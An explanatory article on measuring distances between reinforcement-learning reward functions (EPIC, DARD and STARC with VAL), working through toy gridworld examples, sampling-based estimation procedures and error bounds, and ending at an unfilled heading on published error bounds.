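# Estimating Distances Between Reward Functions From Samples, and How Estimation Error Affects Rankings of Learned Rewards

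## Reward functions and why a distance between them is needed

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent improves its behavior by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training shifts it toward behavior that earns more reward over time. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers, so it in effect defines the task. A programmer can write the reward function for a board game in one line. Nobody knows how to write a correct one for driving a car or dosing a patient, so researchers instead fit a reward function to data about what people want. They then need to know how good the learned function is. A reward distance measures how differently an agent would behave under the learned function and under a reference function, usually the true reward of a benchmark task.

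### A nine-cell world

In a simple example, an agent starts in the center of a three-by-three grid and can move up, right, down or left. A move off the edge leaves it where it was. Three corners are labeled A (top right), B (top left) and C (bottom left), and entering any of them ends the episode. The user prefers A to B and B to C, so the true reward function gives 10 for a move into A, 6 for a move into B, 1 for a move into C and 0 for any other move.

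Each cell is a state, s. A transition (s, a, s') consists of a state, the action taken in it, and the next state. The reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to every transition. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in each state.

The return of a route is its discounted sum of rewards, R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …, where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the two-step route from the center to A has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The routes to B and C have returns of 5.4 and 0.9. A policy's value function gives its expected return from each state. For a policy that heads straight to A, the value is 9 at the center and 10 in the cell just below A. An optimal policy has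 the highest expected return from the start. Regret is the return lost under one reward by following a policy chosen for another. If a faulty reward sends the agent to C, the regret under the true reward is 9 − 0.9 = 8.1.

### Learning a reward from data

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain an expert's recorded demonstrations. Many rewards explain the same behavior, so every method needs an extra rule for choosing among them. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the maximum-entropy version, in which the expert follows a route with probability proportional to the exponential of the route's total reward. The algorithm searches for the reward that makes the recorded demonstrations most likely.

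Demonstrations can be hard to produce, and people often find it easier to say which of two attempts they like better. Learning from preference comparisons usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person picks route 1 over route 2 with probability exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the routes' returns. A user with the true reward above would choose the route to A over the route to B about 97% of the time, since the returns differ by 3.6. Fitting the reward means finding the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable.

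The most direct way to learn a reward function is regression on reward labels. Someone supplies the correct reward for a set of transitions, and a model learns to predict it. The labels must already be correct, so experiments typically take them from a known reward function.

### Testing a reward by training on it

The standard check on a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and notes that it can both reject good rewards and accept bad ones.

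A false negative occurs when a learned reward is fine but is judged bad because the training run failed. Yu and colleagues note that such tests are sensitive to the choice of training algorithm and to chance in the environment. The length of training matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports results for new policies trained from scratch on repaired rewards. Longer training improved the policy in a simulated pandemic, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, performance got worse once training ran well past the number of steps used during the repair.

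False positives are the more worrying error because the test doesn't reveal them. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that learns the order A, C, B. In the nine-cell world, let the learned reward be 10 at A, 1 at B and 6 at C. The agent walks to A and passes the test. If something blocks corner A in deployment, the same reward sends the agent to C, for a true return of 0.9, when it could have got 5.4 at B.

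This can happen with rewards learned in real training runs. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, fitted rewards by regression in gridworlds and Atari games. In one gridworld, a second goal block distorted the learned reward's outputs, yet the reward still trained a good policy. But they also described a changed environment in which an agent following such a reward would earn a true return of zero. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a related failure in preference learning, where the policy and the reward usually train together. The policy can end up competent even though the finished reward cannot train a new policy from scratch. The severity of this failure depends on the reward model's design and the trajectories in the dataset.

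McKinney and colleagues recommend more retraining as a remedy, but retraining costs money and may be unsafe where the policy has to learn online. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give health care and autonomous vehicles as examples of such settings. One alternative is to check the reward on held-out data, but Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that good accuracy on one set of data guarantees little about the situations an agent will seek out once it starts optimizing the reward. Another is to compare rankings of whole trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, did this for lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. They ranked 500 trajectories by the learned reward and by the true one, then computed the rank correlation.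 This avoided a training run for every candidate reward, though the trajectories came from checkpoints of a policy being trained on the true reward.

### Why plain subtraction fails

Even when the true reward is available, the L2 distance between it and another reward function can be badly misleading, as Skalse and colleagues show in *STARC*. This distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two functions over all transitions.

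L2 distance depends on the scale of the rewards, which has no effect on what the agent does. Multiplying the true reward R of the nine-cell world by 10 multiplies every return by 10, so R and 10R order all policies identically. But their L2 distance over the 24 moves available from the six unlettered cells is about 149. The rewards 0.01R and −0.01R order policies in exactly opposite ways, so −0.01R makes C the best of the three corners and A the worst. Yet their L2 distance is only 0.33, and shrinking the factor makes it arbitrarily small.

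### Changes that leave behavior alone

A useful distance has to be unaffected by any change to a reward that preserves the ordering of policies. The simplest such change is multiplying the reward by a positive constant, which is called positive scaling.

Potential shaping is less obvious. It adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition, where Φ, the potential, is any bounded function of states that is zero where episodes end. Engineers use it to give an agent hints along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to build potentials from distances to a goal, and traced some well-known bugs in hand-made hints to bonuses that did not have this form. The reason it is safe is that the additions cancel along any route. Over n steps the shaping contributes

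[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials in the middle cancel, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is zero if the episode has ended and shrinks to zero if it goes on forever. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state, which no policy can influence.

In the nine-cell world, let Φ be −10 times the number of steps to A, except in the lettered corners, where it is zero. Going right from the center now gives a bonus of 0.9 × (−10) + 20 = 11, and the step up into A gives another 10, for a discounted total of 11 + 0.9 × 10 = 20. Going left from the center gives a bonus of −7, and the step down into C gives 30, for a discounted total of −7 + 0.9 × 30 = 20. The returns of the three routes rise from 9, 5.4 and 0.9 to 29, 25.4 and 20.9. The gaps between them are unchanged,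 so all regrets are unchanged too.

The third harmless change, S'-redistribution, moves reward among the possible next states but keeps the expected reward of each state-action pair the same. This requires some randomness in the environment. Suppose the floor below A is wet, so that "up" reaches A with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in place. The true reward gives 10 for arriving and 0 for slipping, an average of 8. A reward that gives 9 for arriving and 4 for slipping also averages 8, so every policy has the same expected return under both. S'-redistribution also covers arbitrary changes to the reward of transitions that cannot happen, such as a jump from the center straight to A.

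Unlike potential shaping, S'-redistribution is harmless only under the dynamics used to compute the averages. A reward of −10 for arriving and 80 for slipping averages 8 on the wet floor, but once the floor dries, every arrival at A earns −10. More generally, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that wherever the dynamics change, a redistributed reward can take any expected value. Potential shaping avoids this problem because the cancellation above doesn't depend on the dynamics. As Gleave and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: for any other additive change, there is some reward and some dynamics for which the optimal policies become entirely different.

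*STARC* quotes a theorem by Skalse and Abate that, in a fixed environment whose states are all reachable, two rewards order all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of scaling, shaping and S'-redistribution. Having the same optimal policy is a weaker condition. The A, C, B reward has the same optimal policy as the true reward as long as A is open, but no combination of the three changes turns one into the other.

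Learned rewards do differ in these ways, because the data often cannot rule the differences out. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed in 2022 that shaping and S'-redistribution remain undetermined even with unlimited demonstrations from an expert who favors better actions but sometimes errs. Comparisons between complete routes can also miss shaping. In the nine-cell world, all such routes start at the center, so the shaping above adds 20 to each of them and no comparison can reveal it.

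### Pearson distance

Since different reward functions can be equivalent, the distance between them should be a pseudometric. A pseudometric is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality (going from one reward to another through a third is never shorter than going directly), and can be zero between functions that are not identical. Gleave and colleagues point out that the triangle inequality helps when querying the true reward takes substantial resources. A benchmark's builders can fit a stand-in once and compare every candidate with it, and the error in each measured distance is at most the distance between the stand-in and the true reward.

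Most reward distances rest on the Pearson correlation. Draw a transition at random from a coverage distribution, a chosen probability distribution over transitions, and let X and Y be its rewards under the two functions. Their correlation is

ρ = E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)] / (σ_X σ_Y),

where μ stands for a mean and σ for a standard deviation. It is 1 when Y rises in exact proportion to X, 0 when the two have no linear relation, and −1 when Y falls exactly as X rises. The Pearson distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which turns these values into 0, about 0.71 and 1. That middle value is worth remembering when reading published results: *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which uses a distance of this type, gives 0.7 as the typical score of two unrelated rewards.

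The Pearson distance does not change when a reward is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it. It puts R and 10R at distance 0, and 0.01R and −0.01R at distance 1, which fixes the problem with L2. However, shaping a reward can still change its Pearson distance to other rewards. With equal weight on the 24 moves of the nine-cell world, the Pearson distance from the true reward is 0.33 to the A, C, B reward and 0.48 to the shaped version of the true reward, so the harmless change produces a larger distance than the harmful one. The main reward distances (EPIC, DARD and the STARC metrics) therefore replace each reward with a standard representative before comparing them, so that shaped versions of the same reward become equal. This step is called canonicalization.

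### Too many transitions to count

Canonicalization is the step that is hard to calculate exactly, because the standard form of a reward on one transition depends on its average over many others. The nine-cell world has 9 × 4 × 9 = 324 triples (s, a, s'), few enough to list. A 20 by 20 grid with 4 actions has 400 × 4 × 400 = 640,000, which a computer can still handle. But the count grows with the square of the number of states, so a 40 by 40 grid has more than ten million. In continuous tasks the count is infinite. Reacher, a simulated robot arm on which Skalse and colleagues tested a STARC metric, describes each state with 11 real numbers and each action with 2, so a triple contains 24 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into ten bins would still leave 10²⁴ triples.

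The reward values themselves are often missing. Nyanhongo and colleagues consider datasets that contain rewards only for recorded transitions, and many other transitions may be impossible to record. If the agent on the 20 by 20 grid moves one cell at a time without slipping, each state and action has a single outcome, so at most 1,600 of the 640,000 triples (0.25%) can occur.

In practice, researchers estimate the distance from a sample, which can be small. For robot-manipulation and locomotion tasks, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports distances computed from 1,024 transitions, with 128 samples for the canonicalization.

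## How the main reward distances are computed from samples

EPIC, DARD and the STARC metrics all canonicalize both rewards, converting each to a standard form, and then compare the results on a sample of transitions. The comparison is nearly the same for all of them. They differ in how they canonicalize, mainly in which transitions they average over.

A world with three rooms is small enough to work through by hand. The action "go" takes the agent from room 1 to room 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The action "stay" leaves it where it is. The reward function gives 9 to a transition from room 2 to room 3, whatever the action, and 0 to everything else, so it also gives 9 to the triple (2, stay, 3), which can never occur. The discount γ is 0.9.

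### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues define the canonicalized reward as

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γ·E[R(s', A, S')] − E[R(s, A, S')] − γ·E[R(S, A, S')],

where S and S' are independent random states and A is a random action. The second term is the average reward for leaving s', the third is the average reward for leaving s, and the last is an overall average that is the same for every transition. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers R(s, a, s'), but it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. Subtracting that average cancels the change.

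Take the transition (2, go, 3) in the three-room world, with all rooms and actions equally likely. The average reward for leaving room 3 is 0. For room 2 it is 3, since one next room in three pays 9. The overall average is 1. The canonicalized reward is therefore

9 + 0.9 × 0 − 3 − 0.9 × 1 = 5.1.

In larger environments, a program estimates the distance as follows:

1. Draw a batch of N_V transitions (s, a, s') from the coverage distribution.
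2. Draw a second batch of N_M state-action pairs (x, u), where x will serve as a next state.
3. For each transition in the first batch, compute R(s, a, s') + γ × (the mean of R(s', u, x)) − (the mean of R(s, u, x)), taking both means over the whole second batch.
4. Do this for both rewards and compute the Pearson distance between the two lists of N_V numbers.

Step 3 leaves out the overall average because the Pearson distance ignores constants. Estimating it would take another N_M² reward evaluations.

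The computation takes on the order of N_V·N_M reward evaluations, because it combines every transition in the first batch with every pair in the second. In their main experiments, Gleave and colleagues set both batch sizes to 32,768, or about a billion reward evaluations per comparison. They drew the second batch's states and actions independently of each other, from the same data as the first batch. Only N_V + N_M samples are needed from the environment, so nearly all of the computation is spent evaluating the reward.

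How well does this estimate remove shaping when N_M is small? The formula guarantees invariance for exact averages, and one might expect a small batch to leave some shaping behind. It turns out that the estimate is exactly invariant at any batch size. To see this, add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward and write m for the mean of Φ(x) over the second batch. The three terms in step 3 change by

- γΦ(s') − Φ(s), from the reward itself,
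- γ(γm − Φ(s')) = γ²m − γΦ(s'), from the average for leaving s',
- −(γm − Φ(s)) = −γm + Φ(s), from the average for leaving s.

The sum is (γ² − γ)m. Φ(s) and Φ(s') cancel, and the remainder is the same for every transition because they all use the same batch. This constant does not affect the Pearson correlation. Subtracting an overall average estimated from the same batch would also remove it.

The three-room world shows the effect with a deliberately poor batch of four pairs whose next rooms are 3, 3, 1 and 2. Let Φ be 0, 10 and 20 in rooms 1, 2 and 3, so m = 12.5.

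| | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 9 | 17 | −20 |
| Canonicalized with exact averages, constant left out | 2.7 | 6 | 0 |
| Canonicalized with the batch | 4.05 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Shaped reward, canonicalized with the batch | 2.925 | 3.375 | −1.125 |

The last two rows differ by 1.125 (0.09 × 12.5) in every column, so the estimated distance between the reward and its shaped version is exactly zero. This exact invariance removes one source of error, but the batch estimates are still well off the exact values (4.5 instead of 6), so the estimated distance between two rewards that really differ can still be wrong.

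The result depends on using the same batch for every transition. If the program draws a new batch for each transition to make the errors independent, m varies from transition to transition and the leftover becomes noise. At γ = 0.9, this noise is 0.09 times the sampling error of m if both averages share the new batch, and about 1.2 times that error if each average has its own. The estimator's discount must also match the one used for shaping. If the shaping uses 0.99 and the estimator uses 0.95, a term of 0.04Φ(s') remains, which varies between transitions.

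The derivation also requires that the program can query the reward at any triple, including impossible ones. In a fixed dataset of recorded rewards, the average for each state covers only the next states that follow it in the data. The leftover then differs between transitions. It equals γ²m(s') − γm(s), where m(s) is the mean potential of the next states recorded after s. Nyanhongo and colleagues designed SRRD for such datasets by combining features of the EPIC and DARD canonicalizations.

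### DARD

Most of the triples in EPIC's averages cannot occur. In the nine-cell world, the average reward for leaving the center covers 36 triples (4 actions times 9 next cells), of which only 4 are possible. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment. Their canonicalized reward does not depend on the dynamics.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that pairing states at random works poorly for learned rewards. A model trained on real transitions is not trained on impossible ones, so its output on them can be almost anything. They give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. In one of their test environments, an agent has to reach a goal while other balls bounce around. Pairing states at random moves every ball to an unrelated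 position in a single step. The learned rewards take squared distances between the old and new positions as inputs, and those inputs become far larger than anything in the training data.

A single wrong reward value has little effect on the canonicalizing terms. A formula in the EPIC paper implies that, when all cells and actions are equally likely, an error of 100 on one triple of the nine-cell world shifts these terms by at most about 3.1 on any transition. However, a learned reward can be wrong on all 32 impossible triples out of a cell, and if those errors tend in the same direction, they do not average out.

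Wulfe and colleagues keep the structure of EPIC but replace the random next states with plausible ones from a transition model, a program that predicts the next state from a state and an action. Their canonicalized reward is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γ·E[R(s', A, S'')] − E[R(s, A, S')] − γ·E[R(S', A, S'')].

Here S' is a state that could follow s after a random action, and S'' is a state that could follow s'. The last term, the cross term, covers transitions from S' to S''. Unlike in EPIC, this term varies with the transition being evaluated, so the program cannot skip it.

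For (2, go, 3) in the three-room world, the average reward from room 3 is still 0. The average from room 2 is now 4.5, because "go" earns 9 and "stay" earns 0. The cross term averages the rewards of the four triples (3, go, 1), (3, stay, 3), (2, go, 1) and (2, stay, 3). Only the last has a nonzero reward, so the average is 9/4 = 2.25. The canonicalized reward is 9 + 0 − 4.5 − 0.9 × 2.25 = 2.475.

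To estimate this, the program takes N_A actions at both s and s' and draws N_T next states for each action from the model. It averages the reward over each set of outcomes. For the cross term, it combines every outcome from s with every outcome from s', so the amount of computation is of order N_V·N_A²·N_T². The second stage, the Pearson distance, is the same as in EPIC. Wulfe and colleagues compared rewards on 100,000 transitions and treated the dynamics as deterministic, so N_T = 1. In the environment with the balls, they used 8 values for each of the two action components, which gave 64 actions, 4,096 triples in each cross term, and about 410 million triples in total. In Reacher, the simulated robot arm, they used 16 actions, so each cross term had 256 triples.

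Shaping cancels completely in this estimate. Write m' for the mean potential of the sampled successors of s, and m'' for that of the successors of s'. The changes are

- γΦ(s') − Φ(s), from the reward itself,
- γ²m'' − γΦ(s'), from the average for leaving s',
- −γm' + Φ(s), from the average for leaving s,
- −γ²m'' + γm', from the cross term.

These add up to zero for each transition separately, again provided that the program can query the reward at every triple in the averages. They cancel because the cross term reuses the samples from the other two averages. With fresh samples, m' and m'' would take slightly different values in the last line, leaving a remainder that varies from one transition to the next. The program doesn't have to combine all the pairs. Matching each successor of s with one successor of s' leaves both means unchanged, so the shaping still cancels. This reduces the computation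 to order N_V·N_A·N_T but makes the cross term noisier. Wulfe and colleagues mention a sampling scheme that needs less computation for this term but do not discuss its effect on invariance.

The derivation holds even if the transition model is inaccurate. Wulfe and colleagues point out that arbitrary errors in the model therefore cannot make two rewards look different if they are equivalent on all triples. For other pairs, a model that predicts impossible next states may make two rewards look different even though they agree on every possible transition, and a model that misses possible next states may make different rewards look alike. In their driving example, a model trained on data with few collisions never predicts one, so the averages miss any disagreement about collisions. That disagreement can still affect the distance through the first term, R(s, a, s'), but only if the comparison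 data contain a collision.

Subtracting the average reward of neighboring transitions has a further weakness. If all the neighbors have nearly the same reward, the subtraction leaves little except the noise of the learned model. Wulfe and colleagues found this in robotic tasks with short time steps and smooth rewards, such as the negative distance to a goal, and they advise against using DARD in such tasks.

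### Impossible transitions in the cross term

DARD can still include impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that the step from S' to S'' may not be feasible, because S'' follows the original s' and not the sampled S'. They consider such steps much closer to reality than those in EPIC, and found learned rewards fairly insensitive to them. In the nine-cell world, the cross term for the step from the center to the cell on its right covers 16 triples, of which 12 are impossible, including one that goes from the left edge straight into corner A.

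Skalse and colleagues argue that DARD's dependence on impossible transitions defeats the purpose of using the dynamics. Their counterexample has three states in a circle, and every action moves the agent to the next state. Two rewards are zero on all possible transitions. On the impossible ones, the first reward is 1 for one action and the second is 1 for the other. The DARD distance between them is still positive.

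This example is weaker evidence about the cross term than it seems. Skalse and colleagues pick s and s' independently in the comparison stage too, so impossible transitions enter directly through R(s, a, s'). Wulfe and colleagues compare rewards on transitions that the agent made. On those transitions, each state in the circle has only one successor, every triple in the cross term is possible, and both canonicalized rewards are zero throughout, so the Pearson correlation is undefined.

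The three-room world shows that the objection holds even when the comparison uses only possible transitions. Let a second reward match the first everywhere except that it assigns 0 to the impossible triple (2, stay, 3). Every policy has the same return under both rewards. But the cross term for (2, go, 3) is now 0, and the canonicalized reward rises from 2.475 to 4.5. With equal weight on the six possible transitions, the DARD distance between the two rewards is 0.14. EPIC, which is supposed to count differences on impossible transitions, also gives 0.14. How much this matters depends on how inaccurate a learned reward is on the near-possible triples in the cross term.

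Skalse and colleagues also criticize this term because it depends on s and s' jointly. Potential shaping cannot do this, so the canonicalized reward is generally not a shaped version of the original. It is unclear whether the two rewards rank policies in the same order. Nobody has shown that two rewards with the same DARD form must be equivalent, and canonicalizing a second time can change the result again. Neither DARD nor EPIC removes S'-redistribution. In *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022) had already called both distances ad hoc, with serious pathologies in some settings. Gleave is the lead author of the EPIC paper and a co-author of the STARC paper.

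### STARC metrics with VAL

A STARC metric is a distance between rewards computed in three steps. The first step applies a linear canonicalization, which gives two rewards the same canonical form if and only if they differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution. The second step divides each canonical form by its norm, a measure of its size, to remove the scale. A canonical form that is zero everywhere stays at zero. The third step measures the distance between the two normalized rewards. Different choices of canonicalization, norm and distance give different STARC metrics.

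VAL, short for Value-Adjusted Levelling, is the canonicalization that Skalse and colleagues recommend for large environments:

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S') − V(s)].

V is the value function of some fixed policy under the reward R, and S' is the next state the environment produces after action a in state s. The right-hand side does not depend on s', so every next state receives the same number, which removes S'-redistribution. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage, and it measures how much better it is to take action a now and follow the fixed policy afterwards than to follow the policy from the start.

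In the three-room world, let the fixed policy choose "go" and "stay" with equal probability. Its values are 14.80 in room 1, 18.09 in room 2 and 12.11 in room 3. For "go" in room 2, VAL gives

9 + 0.9 × 12.11 − 18.09 = 1.81,

and for "stay" it gives −1.81. "Go" also comes out positive in rooms 1 and 3, at 1.48 and 1.21, because it brings the agent closer to the next reward of 9. The reward on (2, stay, 3) appears nowhere in the calculation, so VAL puts the two rewards that DARD separates by 0.14 at distance zero.

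An estimate takes more machinery than for EPIC or DARD:

1. Choose a policy and keep it fixed. Skalse and colleagues use the uniformly random policy, which explores widely and whose value function is easy to estimate.
2. For each reward, fit a value function for that policy. In Reacher, they trained a four-layer neural network with SARSA, an algorithm that adjusts the value estimate for one step to agree with the reward plus the estimate for the next.
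3. Sample states and actions, draw next states from the environment, and average R(s, a, S') + γV(S') − V(s) over those next states. A deterministic environment like Reacher needs only one next state per pair.
4. Estimate each norm from the same kind of sample, divide by it, and average the differences.

The fourth step is possible because the number of transitions cancels. The L2 norm of a reward over n transitions is √n times its root mean square, so dividing both rewards by their norms removes the factors of √n from the final distance and leaves only averages. Skalse and colleagues also allow the Pearson distance in this step, after subtracting the mean from each canonicalized reward. They prove that the EPIC distance is half the L2 distance between normalized canonicalized rewards, as long as the comparison and the averages use the same distributions. An L2 STARC distance can therefore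 be as large as 2, while EPIC and DARD distances are at most 1.

VAL takes computation of order N_V times the number of next states per transition, plus one fitted value function for each reward. Comparing 20 candidates with a true reward therefore takes 21 fits. Each fit is a training run, though it only evaluates a fixed policy, which is usually much easier than finding a good one.

Errors in those fits can also keep VAL from fully cancelling shaping. With exact values, the value function of the shaped reward is V − Φ, so the extra terms γΦ(S') − Φ(s) and −γΦ(S') + Φ(s) add up to zero. The V − Φ relation requires the potential to be zero where episodes end, so the program should set the fitted value to zero there too.

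In practice, the program fits one network to the original reward and another to the shaped one. Let their errors be e₁ and e₂. The two estimated canonical forms then differ by

γE[e₂(S') − e₁(S')] − (e₂(s) − e₁(s)).

This is a shaping term whose potential is the difference between the two errors, averaged over next states. The comparison is unaffected only if this expression is constant, as it is when the errors are identical. Training the networks separately does nothing to ensure this. If the second network overestimates the value of room 2 by 1, the canonicalized reward for "go" in room 2 falls from 1.81 to 0.81, and the one for "go" in room 1 rises from 1.48 to 2.38. Correcting this requires better value functions, and drawing more transitions in steps 3 and 4 does not help.

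Replacing the networks with average returns is one way to restore exact invariance. From each state it needs, the program would run the fixed policy several times and score the same runs under both rewards. Shaping changes the return of every complete run from s by exactly −Φ(s), so the cancellation holds for any number of runs, provided that both rewards also share the next states in step 3. This requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state and run each episode to its end, and it could take far more computation than using a fitted network.

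Skalse and colleagues suggest another shortcut, which is to compute V in a different environment designed to make the calculation easy. This is safe only for removing shaping. The shaping argument holds in any environment, but S'-redistribution preserves average rewards only under one set of dynamics. Two redistributed versions of a reward can therefore have different value functions in the substitute environment, and VAL would then no longer give them the same form.

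### What each method requires

EPIC needs only a set of states and actions from the environment, but it has to evaluate the reward on impossible transitions. This is risky when the reward is a neural network trained on a narrow set of trajectories, though harmless when it is a hand-written formula that gives sensible values for every transition.

DARD needs a transition model to predict the results of many actions from the same state. A log of past behavior contains only the action the agent took, so the model has to come from a simulator or from training. Wulfe and colleagues tested both. Prediction is fairly easy for the learned models because DARD looks only one step ahead, so errors don't build up over a long simulated run.

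VAL needs policy evaluation and next states from the environment, whose dynamics are usually unknown. Skalse and colleagues argue that VAL only requires sampling from the dynamics, which any reinforcement learning setup allows, and that a user who cares about a different deployment environment can sample from that one instead. This works well when a simulator is available, but less well for a fixed set of medical records, where nobody can try a treatment again to see what else might have happened. It also doesn't help a user who cannot say what the deployment environment will be like. For that case, Skalse and colleagues describe variants of STARC that ignore the dynamics. These variants have weaker guarantees and are similar to EPIC.

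EPIC compares rewards across all possible dynamics, while VAL compares them in one environment. DARD is also meant for one environment, but its cross term still includes some transitions from outside it. When the EPIC distance between two rewards is large and the VAL distance is small, the reason may be that the rewards differ on transitions that cannot happen in that environment. Whether that difference matters depends on how likely the environment is to change and on whether the learned reward's values for those transitions are meaningful.

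### Baselines and running times

Gleave and colleagues also defined two simpler distances to compare with EPIC. One is Episode Return Correlation (ERC), the Pearson distance between the returns that two rewards assign to the same sampled episodes. Shaping does not change ERC if all episodes start in the same state and either end with zero potential or continue forever. If the starting state varies, shaping both rewards can push the distance toward 0 or 1.

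Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) takes the smallest distance from one reward to any scaled and shaped version of the other, and divides it by the same quantity for a reward that is zero everywhere. Outside small environments, finding the nearest version requires gradient descent on the scale and on a neural network that represents the potential. This search may stop short of the minimum in both the numerator and the denominator, so the result can be too high or too low.

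Gleave and colleagues timed these methods on PointMass, a task in which the agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. They used each method to make 25 comparisons among five rewards, all on the same computer. The last row is their estimate of the time needed to train policies on the rewards instead.

| Method | Time | Samples from the environment | Reward evaluations | Repetitions |
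|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, batches of 4,096 | 17 seconds | 8,192 | 17 million | 3 |
| EPIC, batches of 32,768 | 1.9 hours | 65,536 | 1.07 billion | 30 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 6.6 million | 6.6 million | – |
| NPEC | 8.3 hours | 75 million | 75 million | 3 |
| Policy training | 4.1 hours | 75 million | 75 million | 3 |

EPIC evaluates the reward far more often than it samples the environment, so it suits a fast reward function and a slow simulator. If a reward model took a second per evaluation, a billion evaluations would be impractical, and even the small version of EPIC would take more than six months on one machine without parallel processing. ERC evaluates the reward only once per step, so it would work better with a slow reward model, but it needs about 100 times as many environment steps as the larger version of EPIC.

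## How large the error of one estimated distance is

An estimated reward distance can be wrong for four reasons:

- The comparison batch, the N_V transitions on which the program correlates the two canonicalized rewards, is only a sample.
- The averaging batch, the N_M state-action pairs behind the canonicalizing averages, is only a sample too.
- Some of the reward values or fitted value functions in the calculation are wrong.
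- The coverage distribution omits transitions that matter.

Drawing more samples from the same source reduces the errors from the two batches, but not the errors from wrong values or omitted transitions, so an estimate can be very precise and still far from the true distance.

### A worst-case bound for the averaging batch

In EPIC, the averaging batch introduces an error of γg(s') − g(s), apart from a constant, in the canonicalized reward of a transition from s to s'. Here g(s) is the batch average for leaving s minus the exact average. In the three-room world, the batch of four pairs gave an average of 4.5 for leaving room 2, where the exact average is 3, so g was 1.5 for room 2 and 0 for the other rooms. Apart from the constant, the canonicalized reward was therefore 1.5 too low for the transition from room 2 to room 3 and 1.35 too high for the transition from room 1 to room 2.

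A random draw from room 2 has a one-in-three chance of earning 9, so the average over N_M pairs has a standard error of 4.24/√N_M. This error is 2.1 for four pairs and 0.023 for the 32,768 pairs that Gleave and colleagues used.

In most environments, these standard errors are not known in advance. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that needs only the range of the rewards, although the papers on reward distances do not derive it. The inequality states that if N independent values all lie between −c and c, their average differs from its expected value by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−Nt²/(2c²)). Assume that both rewards lie between −B and B.

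1. For one transition, the program averages N_M independent terms of the form γR(s', u, x) − R(s, u, x). Each lies between −(1+γ)B and (1+γ)B. The average is therefore off by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−N_M·ε²/(2(1+γ)²B²)).
2. Two rewards on N_V transitions require 2N_V such averages. The chance that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, which statisticians call the union bound. Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for ε gives ε = (1+γ)B·√(2·ln(4N_V/δ)/N_M). With probability at least 1 − δ, every canonicalized value is within ε of its exact value, up to the constant that the Pearson distance ignores.
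3. Standardize each list of canonicalized values by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ. Gleave and colleagues show that the Pearson distance is half the root-mean-square difference between the standardized lists. Moving every value in a list by at most ε changes its standardized version by at most 2ε/σ, half of it from the move itself and half from the change in the standard deviation. The old and new lists are thus at most ε/σ apart in Pearson distance. By the triangle inequality, the distance between rewards A and B moves by at most ε/σ_A + ε/σ_B.

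If B = 1, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05, each batch has 32,768 samples and both canonicalized rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, then ε is 0.060 and the error changes the distance by at most 0.24. This is a third of the way from identical rewards (0) to unrelated ones (0.71). A slightly sharper argument, which uses the largest angle that an error of size ε can produce between the two lists, lowers the bound to about 0.12.

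The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of N_M. Reducing it from 0.24 to 0.01 would take about 19 million pairs in the averaging batch and 600 billion evaluations of each reward. The bound also depends heavily on σ. If the canonicalized rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, as can happen when a reward is zero almost everywhere, the bound becomes 1.2, which is uninformative because the distance cannot exceed 1.

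Real errors are usually much smaller than this bound. For the three-room world, step 2 gives an ε of 0.26, which is eleven times the actual standard error. Hoeffding's inequality must hold even for rewards that take only the two extreme values of their range, and the union bound must hold for the worst of 65,536 averages. Step 3 also allows for every error shifting the distance in the same direction. If the terms in step 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5, a typical canonicalized value is off by 0.5/√32,768, or 0.003, and the distance by at most about 0.006.

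### Published error bounds

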